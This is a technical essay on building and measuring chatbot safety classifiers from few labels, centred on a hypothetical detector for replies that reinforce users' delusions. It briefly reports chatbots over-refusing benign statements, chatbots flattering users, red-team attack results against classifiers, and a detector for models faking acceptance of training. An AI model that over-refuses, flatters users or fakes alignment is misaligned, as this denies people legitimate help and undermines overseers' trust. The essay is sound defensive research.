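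In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built detectors almost entirely from generated data. Anthropic wanted to stop its chatbot from helping with chemical and other weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. A model without the usual training to refuse then wrote requests and answers for each kind. Other programs paraphrased, translated and disguised these texts. The researchers then fine-tuned one classifier for user messages and another for replies.

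An early version withstood over 3,000 hours of attacks by paid testers, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers then lengthened the list of permitted content, generated more data, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model. The new version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%.

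Without the examples generated from the list of permitted content, the classifiers were much worse at catching attacks, even though they still trained on a general pool of harmless text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues report that including the list improved robustness by over 40%. It covered harmless chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, and everyday topics, and leaving out any of these made the classifiers worse. For delusions, the equivalents might be sympathetic replies, replies that are bad for some other reason (such as dangerous medical advice), and everyday content such as recipes.

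Average refusal rates hid how often the classifiers flagged harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a standard chemistry test but 26% of questions from a much harder one. A delusion detector with a low overall false positive rate could likewise wrongly flag many conversations about philosophy, religion or unusual physics.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a successor on the same kind of data. It assesses each reply together with the user's message, as a delusion detector would have to, and uses a low-compute activation probe to select exchanges for a larger classifier to check. During a month on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much compute as the earlier design, which is consistent with the roughly 1% extra compute Anthropic reports in *next generation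 constitutional classifiers*.

The new design accounts for only part of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a version of the old design with their own rules and thresholds, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. They also say training data closer to real traffic could still improve the classifiers.

Changing the rules takes more work than editing a prompt. The team has to revise the list, generate examples for the changed parts, retrain the classifier and set its threshold again, but it doesn't have to collect new real cases. Sharma, Tong and colleagues used this cycle to fix weaknesses as they found them. When a classifier refused too much of some harmless topic, they could add that topic to the list and retrain. For the delusion detector, the extra work of changing the rules favours a prompted model until the policy's wording settles.

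Both Anthropic systems still relied on real conversations to choose thresholds and measure refusals. Weapons are also an easier subject than delusions in one respect, because most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, whereas chatbots routinely agree with their users.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs can also serve as training data, where they stop a detector from simply flagging a topic such as neighbours. Suppose a user says that the man upstairs coughs whenever they think about him:

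| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting. The coughs follow your thoughts too closely to be a coincidence." | Violates |
| "That sounds exhausting. The coughs may seem to follow your thoughts, but I think it's a coincidence." | Does not violate |

The topic, sympathy and most of the words are the same, so the detector has to use the agreement.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies this idea on a large scale. It divides 46 policies into 2,940 narrow subcategories and pairs each harmful one with a harmless counterpart that uses similar vocabulary. Nearly half of its 1.26 million training prompts are harmless but close to the boundary with harmful ones. The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks, ahead of open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Some of the generated prompts imitate the training portions of such benchmarks,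 which may have raised its score. HaloGuard also classifies only user prompts, so it couldn't detect a reply that reinforces a delusion.

Pairs of images are harder to make. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) started with real unsafe images and written reasons why each was unsafe. A language model turned each reason into a short editing instruction, such as removing a weapon, and an image editor carried it out. A second check used roughly five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same.

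The check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of those that passed, so only about one edit in five was usable. That left 1,510 pairs. The researchers then trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class, with and without the edited twins. Adding the twins improved F1 and AUC on real images that the classifiers hadn't seen, though some of the gain may have come from the larger training sets.

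Helbling and colleagues edited only from unsafe to safe, because this gave more realistic pictures. An unsafe image can often be made safe by removing one detail, but there are many ways to make a safe image unsafe. The method therefore creates more training examples from real unsafe images but can't replace those images. The delusion team could do the same by having a model rewrite each of its 40 real violations so that it no longer agrees with the user.

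### Many examples, few ideas

Generated examples tend to resemble each other, so their number is a poor measure of how much a classifier can learn from them. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* cites earlier work in which probes for truthfulness were as accurate with 10 samples from each dataset as with 800.

A filter can remove the most obvious repetition. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a detector for models that only pretend to accept their training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the examples, and the researchers rejected any that shared more than 30% of its short word sequences with another example or a real response. They also rejected texts that repeated phrases from the writing instructions. But such a filter won't catch replies that express the same idea in entirely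 different words.

Repetition also distorts testing. If 1,000 generated replies follow 20 patterns and the team splits them at random, nearly every test item will closely resemble one in the training set. *Narrow Decision Models* avoids this by dividing the source material before generating anything, so that memorised phrases from one part don't help on another.

### The generator's style

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes generated prompts as grammatically uniform and overly explicit, and warns that a classifier can learn these traits instead of the policy. The prompts also tend to be longer than requested. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore has the generator imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of a real prompt, and write the harmful and harmless versions together so that both have the same style.

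Realistic replies are slightly easier to generate for the delusion detector, since a chatbot wrote the real ones too. Users' messages are harder to imitate. A model asked to play a frightened person at three in the morning may write neat paragraphs that explain the belief clearly, while a real user might send fragments, repeat themselves and leave the belief half stated. With permission, the team could keep real conversations, remove personal details and generate only the final reply.

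Mixing generated positives with real negatives is especially risky, because the detector can get every training example right by recognising generated text. A quick check is to run it on generated replies that don't violate the policy. If it flags many of them, it has probably learned the generator's style.

### The builder's blind spots

A template produces only the kinds of cases its author thought of. Suppose a fifth of real violations concern a belief missing from the template, and the detector catches 20% of those and 90% of the rest. Its real recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%, but its measured recall on a test set from the same template would be 90%. Generating ten times as many examples from that template would leave both figures about the same.

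Asking the model to suggest more beliefs will fill some gaps, though it will probably list the well-known ones first. How the model interprets the harm also affects the examples it generates. If it treats gentle agreement with a delusion as polite, it may include such replies among the negatives. Real cases are a better source of missing categories, even when there are too few to train on. If a user's family reports an unfamiliar kind of delusion, developers can add a row for it to the template the same day.

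## How can accuracy be measured when the harm is rare and changing?

Test sets usually contain far more violations than real traffic does, which can make a poor detector look good. Suppose the delusion detector catches 90% of violating replies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 0.04% of replies violate the policy, the same share as self-harm prompts in OpenAI's sample, its results would look like this:

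| | A million real replies | Balanced test set of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 400 | 1,000 |
| Violations caught | 360 | 900 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | 10 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Recall and the false positive rate are the same in both columns, but precision depends on the base rate:

> precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

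For half of the flagged replies to be real violations, the team would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.036%, or one false alarm in about 2,800 harmless replies.

A test set with few safe examples can hide a high false positive rate. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports that a safety classifier was 85.2% accurate on 11,909 content-safety cases but wrongly flagged 54% of the safe ones. It missed fewer than 2% of the unsafe cases, so only about a quarter of the cases can have been safe. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier that flagged every safe input as crime-related when its thresholds were fitted to a benchmark with no safe examples. More balanced thresholds lowered the false positive rate to 5.5%, which would still mean about 55,000 false alarms in a million safe replies.

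Precision on real traffic is fairly easy to check, because people only have to label a random sample of flagged replies. With 500 labels, the team would expect to find about 17 violations and could estimate that precision is between roughly 2% and 5%.

### Why recall is harder

To measure recall, the team has to find violations that the detector missed. In the example, 40 of the roughly 990,000 unflagged replies are violations, or about one in 25,000.

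If a share *q* of unflagged replies are violations, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *q* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, so a team that labels *n* replies and finds no violations can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it is below 0.004%, a tenth of the base rate, the team needs 3 ÷ 0.00004, or 75,000 labels, which take 625 hours at half a minute each.

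If the detector misses a tenth of violations, 75,000 unflagged replies will contain three violations on average, with only a 5% chance of containing none. A detector with 99% recall would still have about a one in four chance of failing a test that requires the sample to contain no violations.

Labelling mistakes can also inflate the count of missed violations. A person who wrongly marks one harmless reply in 1,000 as a violation would report 75 misses that aren't real, so an expert should recheck every apparent miss.

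Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, applied methods from legal document review to content moderation. They note that real reviews estimate recall from a labelled random sample. Their experiments didn't need one because every item in the datasets already had a label. For a harm with a base rate of 0.04%, estimating a recall of 80% to within 10 points requires a sample containing about 60 violations, which means labelling about 150,000 random items.

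### Labelling more of the high-scoring replies

A cheaper design is to label a larger share of the replies that are likely to be violations, then weight each one by 1 ÷ π, where π is its probability of selection:

> estimated recall = (sum of 1 ÷ π over flagged violations) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ π over all violations found)

Suppose the team divides a million replies into three groups by score and labels some of each:

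| Score | Replies | Labelled | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 18 | 20 | 360 |
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 4,000 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Low | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 360 ÷ 390, or 92%, from only 5,500 labels. But finding no violations in a sample of 1,000 low-scoring replies shows only that violations make up less than about 0.3% of all low-scoring replies. That could be as many as 2,850 missed violations, in which case recall would be as low as 11%. A single violation in that sample would have represented 950 violations and reduced the estimate to 27%.

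This design therefore works well when the detector gives most missed violations a middling score, and badly when it is confidently wrong about them. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends the design for reporting recall under the EU's law on online platforms. It notes that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people supply the final labels. But an unbiased estimate is only correct on average over many samples, so a team with one sample may still get a figure that is far too high.

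Choosing carefully which items to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), labelling 60 items from each of ten groups reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also divided items into groups, but chose likely errors more often within each group (*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, 2026). On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave as precise an estimate of the error rate as about 900 random ones.

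The gains were much smaller on most other datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling likely errors more often without first forming groups was slightly worse than random sampling. The error rates tested ranged from 0.44% to 19%, so a rate of 0.04% would be a harder case.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest takes a weighted sample of this kind every day. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, and is never zero. These samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

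Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, which brought the share of violations in the sample to 20%. The confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as when they used the unmodified score, because a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate. A team should check the width of the confidence interval as well as the number of violations it finds.

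### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A language model can label far more replies than people can, but its mistakes bias the result. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of human labels to correct for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula that amounts to this for a violation rate, counting a violation as 1 and a harmless reply as 0:

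> estimated rate = average machine label over *N* replies + average of (human label − machine label) over *n* other replies

> 95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (human − machine) ÷ *n* + variance of machine labels ÷ *N*)

Suppose the model labels 100,000 replies and flags 550, or 0.55%. People label another 4,000 replies, chosen at random, and find 16 violations. The model flags 20 of those 4,000, including 14 of the violations and six false alarms, and misses the other two violations. It therefore overcounts by four in 4,000, or 0.1 percentage points. Subtracting this from 0.55% gives an estimated rate of 0.45%, with an interval from 0.30% to 0.60%. The human labels alone would give 0.40%, with an interval from 0.20% to 0.60%. Adding the machine labels narrowed the interval as much as labelling another 3,200 replies by hand would have.

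If the model had flagged 60 of the 4,000 replies, with the same 14 correct, the interval would have been about 0.35 points either way. The human labels alone gave 0.20, so adding the machine labels would have made the estimate worse. For a rare harm, the basic method helps only if the model disagrees with people on fewer replies than there are violations. In other words, the model's precision must be above 50%, which many detectors for rare harms don't reach.

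*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the machine labels by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores them, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. PPI++ chooses λ from the data. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased.

Tuning λ prevents most of the damage from poor labels, but it can't make them useful. For a rare harm, the largest possible saving in human labels is roughly precision × recall. That is about 61% for the model that flagged 20 replies, but only 3% for the detector with 3.5% precision and 90% recall.

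The method also has two requirements that are easy to break. The human-labelled replies must come from the same traffic as the machine-labelled ones, so corrections from before a chatbot update may be wrong afterwards. The model must not have learned from the human labels used to correct it. Otherwise it will seem more accurate on those replies than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) describes how to use a small labelled set for both training and correction, by training on part of it, correcting on the rest and then rotating the parts. This gave consistently more precise results than permanently setting some labels aside for training.

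A team might combine both ideas by using scores to choose which replies people label and then correcting the machine labels. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labeled, the methods' intervals contained the true rate only 63–82% of the time, when they should have done so 95% of the time. Intervals from random sampling, with or without prediction-powered correction, contained it 92% of the time.

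Wu and colleagues suspect that the rarity of fraud was the main cause, and that confident mistakes may have made the problem worse. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the guided methods rarely selected them. A sample that includes none of these frauds gives a rate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. When a harm is this rare and the budget this small, simple random sampling is safer, although it is less precise.

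### What uncorrected machine labels do to conclusions

Teams often want to know whether a harm became less common after a change, such as a chatbot update. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how well machine labels support comparisons between groups of texts. They had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time.

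Wrong conclusions usually came from missing a real difference, but false discoveries were also common. Using 100 human labels alone led to fewer false discoveries than using 100,000 machine labels. The false discovery rate was about 10% with the human labels alone, compared with 30–40% when human and machine labels were mixed without correction. Methods that corrected the machine labels reduced false discoveries but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. More accurate models made fewer of these errors, so 2026 models probably do better, but even highly accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

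For a rare harm, false positives do most of the damage. Dobi and colleagues give the relationship:

> measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an update halves the true rate of violations from 0.08% to 0.04%, and the model that labels the replies has 90% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate. The measured rate falls from 0.272% to 0.236%, so a 50% improvement looks like 13%. If the team knows the model's error rates, it can solve for the true rate:

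> true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

This correction depends on knowing the false positive rate very precisely. If the team believed the rate was 0.18% instead of 0.2%, it would estimate the original violation rate as 0.10% instead of 0.08%. Measuring a 0.2% false positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 190,000 human-labeled harmless replies. It is usually more practical to improve the prompt until false positives are rare, as Pinterest does.

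Models also differ in the direction of their errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a lenient model makes a platform look safer than it is, and that switching models partway through a project could reverse its conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific estimates, which come to depend on the choice of model. A team that changes its labelling model should relabel the earlier sample with the new model before comparing the two periods.

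### Auditing the human labels

Human labels also need checking. For each category, OpenAI's auditors checked ten items labelled as violations, which can reveal harmless items labelled by mistake. They also checked ten items per category that the model scored above 0.5, which can reveal violations the labellers missed.

Markov and colleagues then calculated the labellers' F1 for each category, using the auditors' labels as the truth. Suppose auditors confirm eight of the ten labelled violations. Among the ten high-scoring items, they find that labellers correctly marked six as violations and missed two. Precision and recall over the 20 items are both 14 ÷ 16, so F1 is 0.875. A low score in one category shows which instructions need work and which labellers need retraining.

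An audit of ten labels can reveal serious problems but can't measure small ones. If auditors confirm nine of them, the true share of correct labels could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The audit also can't find violations that the labeller marked harmless and the model scored low.

For its other check, OpenAI trained a model on each half of the data and used it to score the other half. This check has a similar gap, because it only finds labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data. If labellers consistently treat agreement about surveillance as harmless, both halves contain the same mistake and neither model will flag the error.

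### Keeping a gold set for testing

The delusion team should split its gold set before using it, keeping one part for editing the policy, choosing prompts and setting thresholds, and the other only for testing. Suppose the team tries 20 wordings of the policy on the same 50 replies, and every wording is really 80% accurate. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 90% by luck. In practice the wordings would share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the best score would still tend to overstate accuracy.

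The same thing happens if the team reads the errors in the test part and fixes the policy in response. Those replies then belong in the editing set, and the team needs new ones for testing. Replies from the same user should also stay on the same side of the split. Moore and colleagues' chat logs came from only 19 people, so a detector could otherwise score well by recognising a user's favourite topics.

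Measuring accuracy requires a test set separate from the labels collected through active learning. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) distinguishes choosing training items to improve a model from choosing test items to measure any model. Violations that the current detector found are especially misleading as test items, because it can already catch them. User reports, keyword searches and random samples are better sources for the test set.

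The number of violations limits how precisely a gold set can measure recall. The table shows the 95% range when a detector catches 90% of them:

| Violations in the test part | Plausible recall |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70–97% |
| 40 | 77–96% |
| 100 | 83–94% |
| 200 | 85–93% |
| 400 | 87–93% |

About 100 violations are enough to distinguish a good detector from a mediocre one, but not to detect an improvement of two or three points. The team would need that many for each type of delusion it wanted to measure separately. These ranges hold only if the violations are typical of those in real traffic, which is hard to ensure when most come from reports and searches.

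Harmless replies are easier to collect. If the detector flags none of 3,000 such replies, its false positive rate is probably below 0.1%. The team can also run the detector on 100,000 random replies and have people label only the ones it flags, since nearly all the rest will be harmless.

Experts should spend most of their time on borderline replies. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in the set chosen as safe, but a third person settled 120 disagreements about posts close to moderated ones and 163 about the moderated posts themselves.

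Mistakes in the gold set can also make a good detector look bad. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a recheck of 1,420 of its classifier's apparent errors on public benchmarks. The developers judged that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, but that only 3% of the apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes. They were judging their own classifier, and rechecking errors alone can only raise its score. A fairer check would include some cases where the classifier and the label agree.

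### Noticing that something has changed

A detector can become less accurate without anyone changing it. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on text from a different period than their training data. The delusion detector might also do worse if users bring up new beliefs or a new chatbot version expresses agreement differently.

Monitoring text for changes can fail to reveal that a classifier is missing more harm. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on older news comments and tested several warning signals on newer ones. The share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.3 points, and the share that were toxic but missed had risen by 1.2 points. Yet a measure of overall change in the text stayed well below its alarm level, and the classifier's average score, its uncertainty and the share of comments it flagged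 barely changed.

Only signals that used human labels raised an alarm in this test. On a second dataset, which people had written to fool classifiers, the classifier's scores and uncertainty did raise an alarm. Automatic signals may catch a large shift but miss a small one, so the team still needs to label some fresh replies every week or month.

Xin and colleagues then retrained the classifier on 800 examples that it was likely to misclassify. Recall on the second dataset rose from 71% to 85%. Retraining on 800 random examples, split equally between the two classes, raised it to 82%. Some of these gains may come from resetting the threshold on new data, which they did only for the retrained versions. Accuracy was still only 60%, so retraining didn't solve the problem.

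When a measured rate jumps, the cause may be the labelling model rather than the traffic. Pinterest reruns the labelling on the same items and sends experts the ones that most influence the estimate. The delusion team could also relabel a stored sample from before the jump. If the rate in that sample has risen too, the labelling model has probably changed.

| What changed | How the team might notice | What expires |
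|---|---|---|
| The policy | The team changed it | Labels that depend on the changed rule, including those in the gold set |
| The harm | User reports or fresh samples contain new kinds of violation | The recall estimate |
| The traffic | Topics, scores or the share of flagged replies shift | The precision estimate and possibly the threshold |
| The labelling model | It gives different labels to the same stored replies | Comparisons between old and new machine labels |

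Old labels usually remain correct when only the harm or the traffic changes, but the gold set may no longer represent current traffic. Precision can also change with the base rate, even if the detector stays the same. If the base rate rose from 0.04% to 0.08%, the precision of the detector in the first example would rise from 3.5% to 6.7%.

A policy change makes some labels wrong, but rarely all of them. After the policy change that altered a fifth of their labels, Lu and colleagues used keyword and embedding-similarity searches to find the affected posts, then relabelled them. If the delusion team stores the policy version and the deciding rule with each label, it can start by relabelling the replies whose labels cite the changed rule, along with similar replies. It should then relabel a random sample of the remaining replies to estimate how many affected labels the search missed.

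## Whom does a detector built from few labels misjudge?

A detector can be right about most people and still make far more mistakes about one group. The extra mistakes can come from the policy's wording, the people or models that label the data, and the examples the team happens to have.

The draft delusion policy exempts beliefs that a religion or a large community shares. A chatbot is allowed to go along with a Catholic's prayers to a saint, but the detector might flag the same response to a member of a healing circle with 300 followers. In some families it is normal to speak of hearing a dead relative's voice. If none of the three psychiatrists labelling the conversations knows this, they may all label a kind reply to a widow who hears her husband's voice as a violation. If the first 40 violations all came from English conversations, the detector has no examples of a chatbot flattering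 someone in Swahili.

Every method of saving labels has its own way of letting such errors in:

| Method | How unequal error gets in |
|---|---|
| Written policy | The model takes an omission literally, or applies its own idea of which groups the policy covers |
| A handful of labels | One or two people's views decide every borderline case |
| Active learning | If the first model is confidently wrong about a group, people rarely label items about that group |
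| Keyword rules | A rule matches a community's everyday words, or misses its words for the harm |
| Labels from a language model | The same leaning affects all 100,000 labels |
| Generated examples | The generator writes mostly in standard English about well-known groups |

### Dialect and the people who label

Much of the early evidence comes from hate-speech detectors. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a small classifier on 24,783 tweets. Other researchers had found the tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, and crowd workers had labelled 77% of them offensive. The classifier flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

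Its accuracy was nevertheless higher on African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. A classifier can wrongly flag many inoffensive tweets in a dialect and still have high accuracy if nearly all the tweets in that dialect are labeled "offensive". If 900 out of 1,000 tweets have that label, wrongly flagging half of the other 100 lowers accuracy by only five percentage points.

The keyword search probably contributed to the bias, and so did the labellers. When Sap and colleagues told new crowd workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the share of African American English tweets that the workers said could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Some of the dialect labels were also surely wrong, because a program had guessed them from the tweets' words.

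For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. However, Black and white raters didn't differ in how offensive they found posts in African American English. In a second study with 571 posts, conservative raters found such posts more offensive than liberal raters did. Recruiting labellers of several races might therefore not have fixed the labels on posts in this dialect.

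Dialect still causes errors in newer systems. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on those in mainstream English.

### Identity terms

An early version of OpenAI's moderation model classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. As with "all immigrants", the group's name had probably appeared mostly in hateful training examples.

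To correct this, Markov and colleagues wrote templates that tended to produce hateful predictions, such as "[subject] is selfish". They filled in the subject with either a real group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. The model has to use the combination of a group and an insult, because neither "black" nor "selfish" alone is enough to predict the label in these examples.

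Adding 69,000 such examples raised average precision (the precision-recall score) on hateful content in real traffic from 0.417 to 0.551. Also adding 60,000 labelled items of real traffic raised it to 0.843, a larger gain. But this score measures how well the model finds hate overall, not whether its errors fall equally on different groups. Markov and colleagues report only that the examples reduced the bias to some degree. The model could still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual-content scores to text containing "her".

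One reason may be that contrasting groups with objects covers only half of the problem. If a training set mentions Latinos only in insults, the word "Latino" still predicts hate, so the set also needs harmless sentences about Latinos. For a delusion detector that reacts to religious words, a complete set would have four kinds of reply:

| | Violates | Does not violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentions angels** | "Yes, the angel is moving your cursor." | "Many people find comfort in praying to angels." |
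| **Doesn't mention angels** | "Yes, your router is reading your mind." | "Try restarting the router." |

With equal numbers of each, the word "angel" no longer predicts the label.

### Language models as moderators

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with over five million queries. In otherwise identical sentences, the names of most marginalised groups received higher hate scores than the name of the dominant group. From one set of 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

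The same reliance on names also led to missed hate speech. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, Perspective, a moderation service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, missed 75% of the hateful texts and OpenAI's service missed 33%. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the services wrongly flagged people arguing against hate speech or using reclaimed slurs about themselves.

Prompted language models are better at this kind of task, but they can still treat groups differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models from Chinese companies on 421 sentence templates, each filled in turn with seven different groups. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full benchmark, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points.

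Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but not the same sentence about women, which it explained as personal dislike of an individual. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates on which it missed hate against women. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but the verdicts also differed.

Wang and Song then added a written definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women narrowed to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes were small enough to be chance. The definition widened Hy4's gap for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It listed national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's explanations mentioned that immigrants weren't on the list. A team that lists protected groups or kinds of delusion in its policy should therefore say whether the list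 is complete.

Unequal error rates can also arise because a test uses different kinds of sentences for different groups. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the sentences were identical apart from the group named, the rate for Black people was only 3.6 points higher. Eight of the model's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes for only some groups. Those eight are still errors, and they would affect people who use the words about themselves.

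It is hard to predict from such studies which groups a new detector will misjudge. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services were most accurate on texts about women, the group on which Wang and Song found the largest gap. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that chatbots also differ in which groups they handle poorly. Many chatbots protected large racial and religious groups better than disabled people, and needlessly applied safeguards to statements such as "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

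### Spreading the labels over clusters

Uncertainty sampling can pass over a group entirely if the model is confidently wrong about it. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, tried to prevent this by spreading the labels over different kinds of text:

1. Divide the unlabelled pool into ten clusters of similar texts, and sort an already labelled development set into the same clusters.
2. Measure the current model's error rate in each cluster.
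3. Share out the next batch of labels in proportion to the error rates.
4. Split each cluster into as many subclusters as it has labels, and have people label the item in each subcluster that the model is least certain about.
5. Retrain the model and return to step 2.

For a batch of *N* labels, cluster *i* gets:

> labels for cluster *i* = *N* × error rate in *i* ÷ (sum of the error rates in all clusters)

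With 50 labels and three clusters whose error rates are 10%, 10% and 30%, the clusters get 10, 10 and 30 labels.

Hassan and Alikhani tested the method on eight datasets with 100 to 300 labels, using BERT as the classifier. It had a higher F1 than random selection in 33 of 40 comparisons and than ordinary uncertainty sampling in 32. It also beat a simpler method, which takes equal numbers of uncertain items from ten fixed clusters, in 28 comparisons, though by more than one point in only 23.

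The D-CALM paper compares how two methods of selecting messages for labelling affect different groups, using a dataset of 5,000 hateful messages. After one round, ordinary uncertainty sampling had selected over 25 messages about Jews on average, but fewer than five about people of colour. D-CALM selected about twice as many about people of colour, and the model made fewer errors on messages about that group. Every message was hateful and the model only had to name the target, so the result doesn't show that D-CALM can find neglected groups in mostly harmless traffic.

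The method also needs more labels than the totals suggest, because the development sets contained about 500 to 2,400 labelled items, more than the method selected. If the delusion team spread its 80 labels over ten clusters, each would have eight, and a single error would change a cluster's error rate by 12.5 percentage points. For a rare harm, a cluster's overall error rate can also be low even when the model misses every violation in it. Hassan and Alikhani suggest using the share of missed violations instead, but that requires known violations in every cluster. With so few labels, the simpler method of labelling some items from each cluster is more realistic.

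### Carrying a threshold into another language

Only about 5% of the training data for OpenAI's 2022 detector was in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues hadn't rigorously tested it on those languages. A detector may need less new data for another language than this suggests. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used activations from ten well-resourced languages to find a direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to languages such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

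The direction still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful requests in the less-resourced languages scored lower. Suppose harmful requests in English score around 8 and harmless ones around 2, so the team sets the threshold at 5. If the scores in Yoruba are around 4 and 0, the detector misses nearly every harmful Yoruba request, though a threshold of 2 would work well.

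One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to choose a better threshold. With Gemma, examples from another less-resourced language worked almost as well, giving an average F1 of 0.908 compared with 0.912 for examples from the new language. With Llama, using another language's examples lowered F1 from 0.804 to 0.628, so the examples had to come from the new language.

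About half of the test requests were harmful, but violations are rare in real traffic, where a threshold based on four examples can't keep the false positive rate below 1%. The delusion team could instead score several thousand random Swahili replies, nearly all of which will be harmless, and set the threshold so that the detector flags the same share as in English. It could then check that the detector still catches a few known Swahili violations.

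### What 30 examples can show

Among the 40 harmless replies in the delusion team's gold set, a dialect that a tenth of users write in would account for about four. Even 30 would say little. If the detector wrongly flags three of 30, the estimated false positive rate is 10%, and the standard error is:

> √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 30) = 0.055

The simple 95% range is 10 ± 1.96 × 5.5 points, or −1% to 21%. A rate can't be negative, and the Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives 3% to 26%. If the detector flags none of the 30, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

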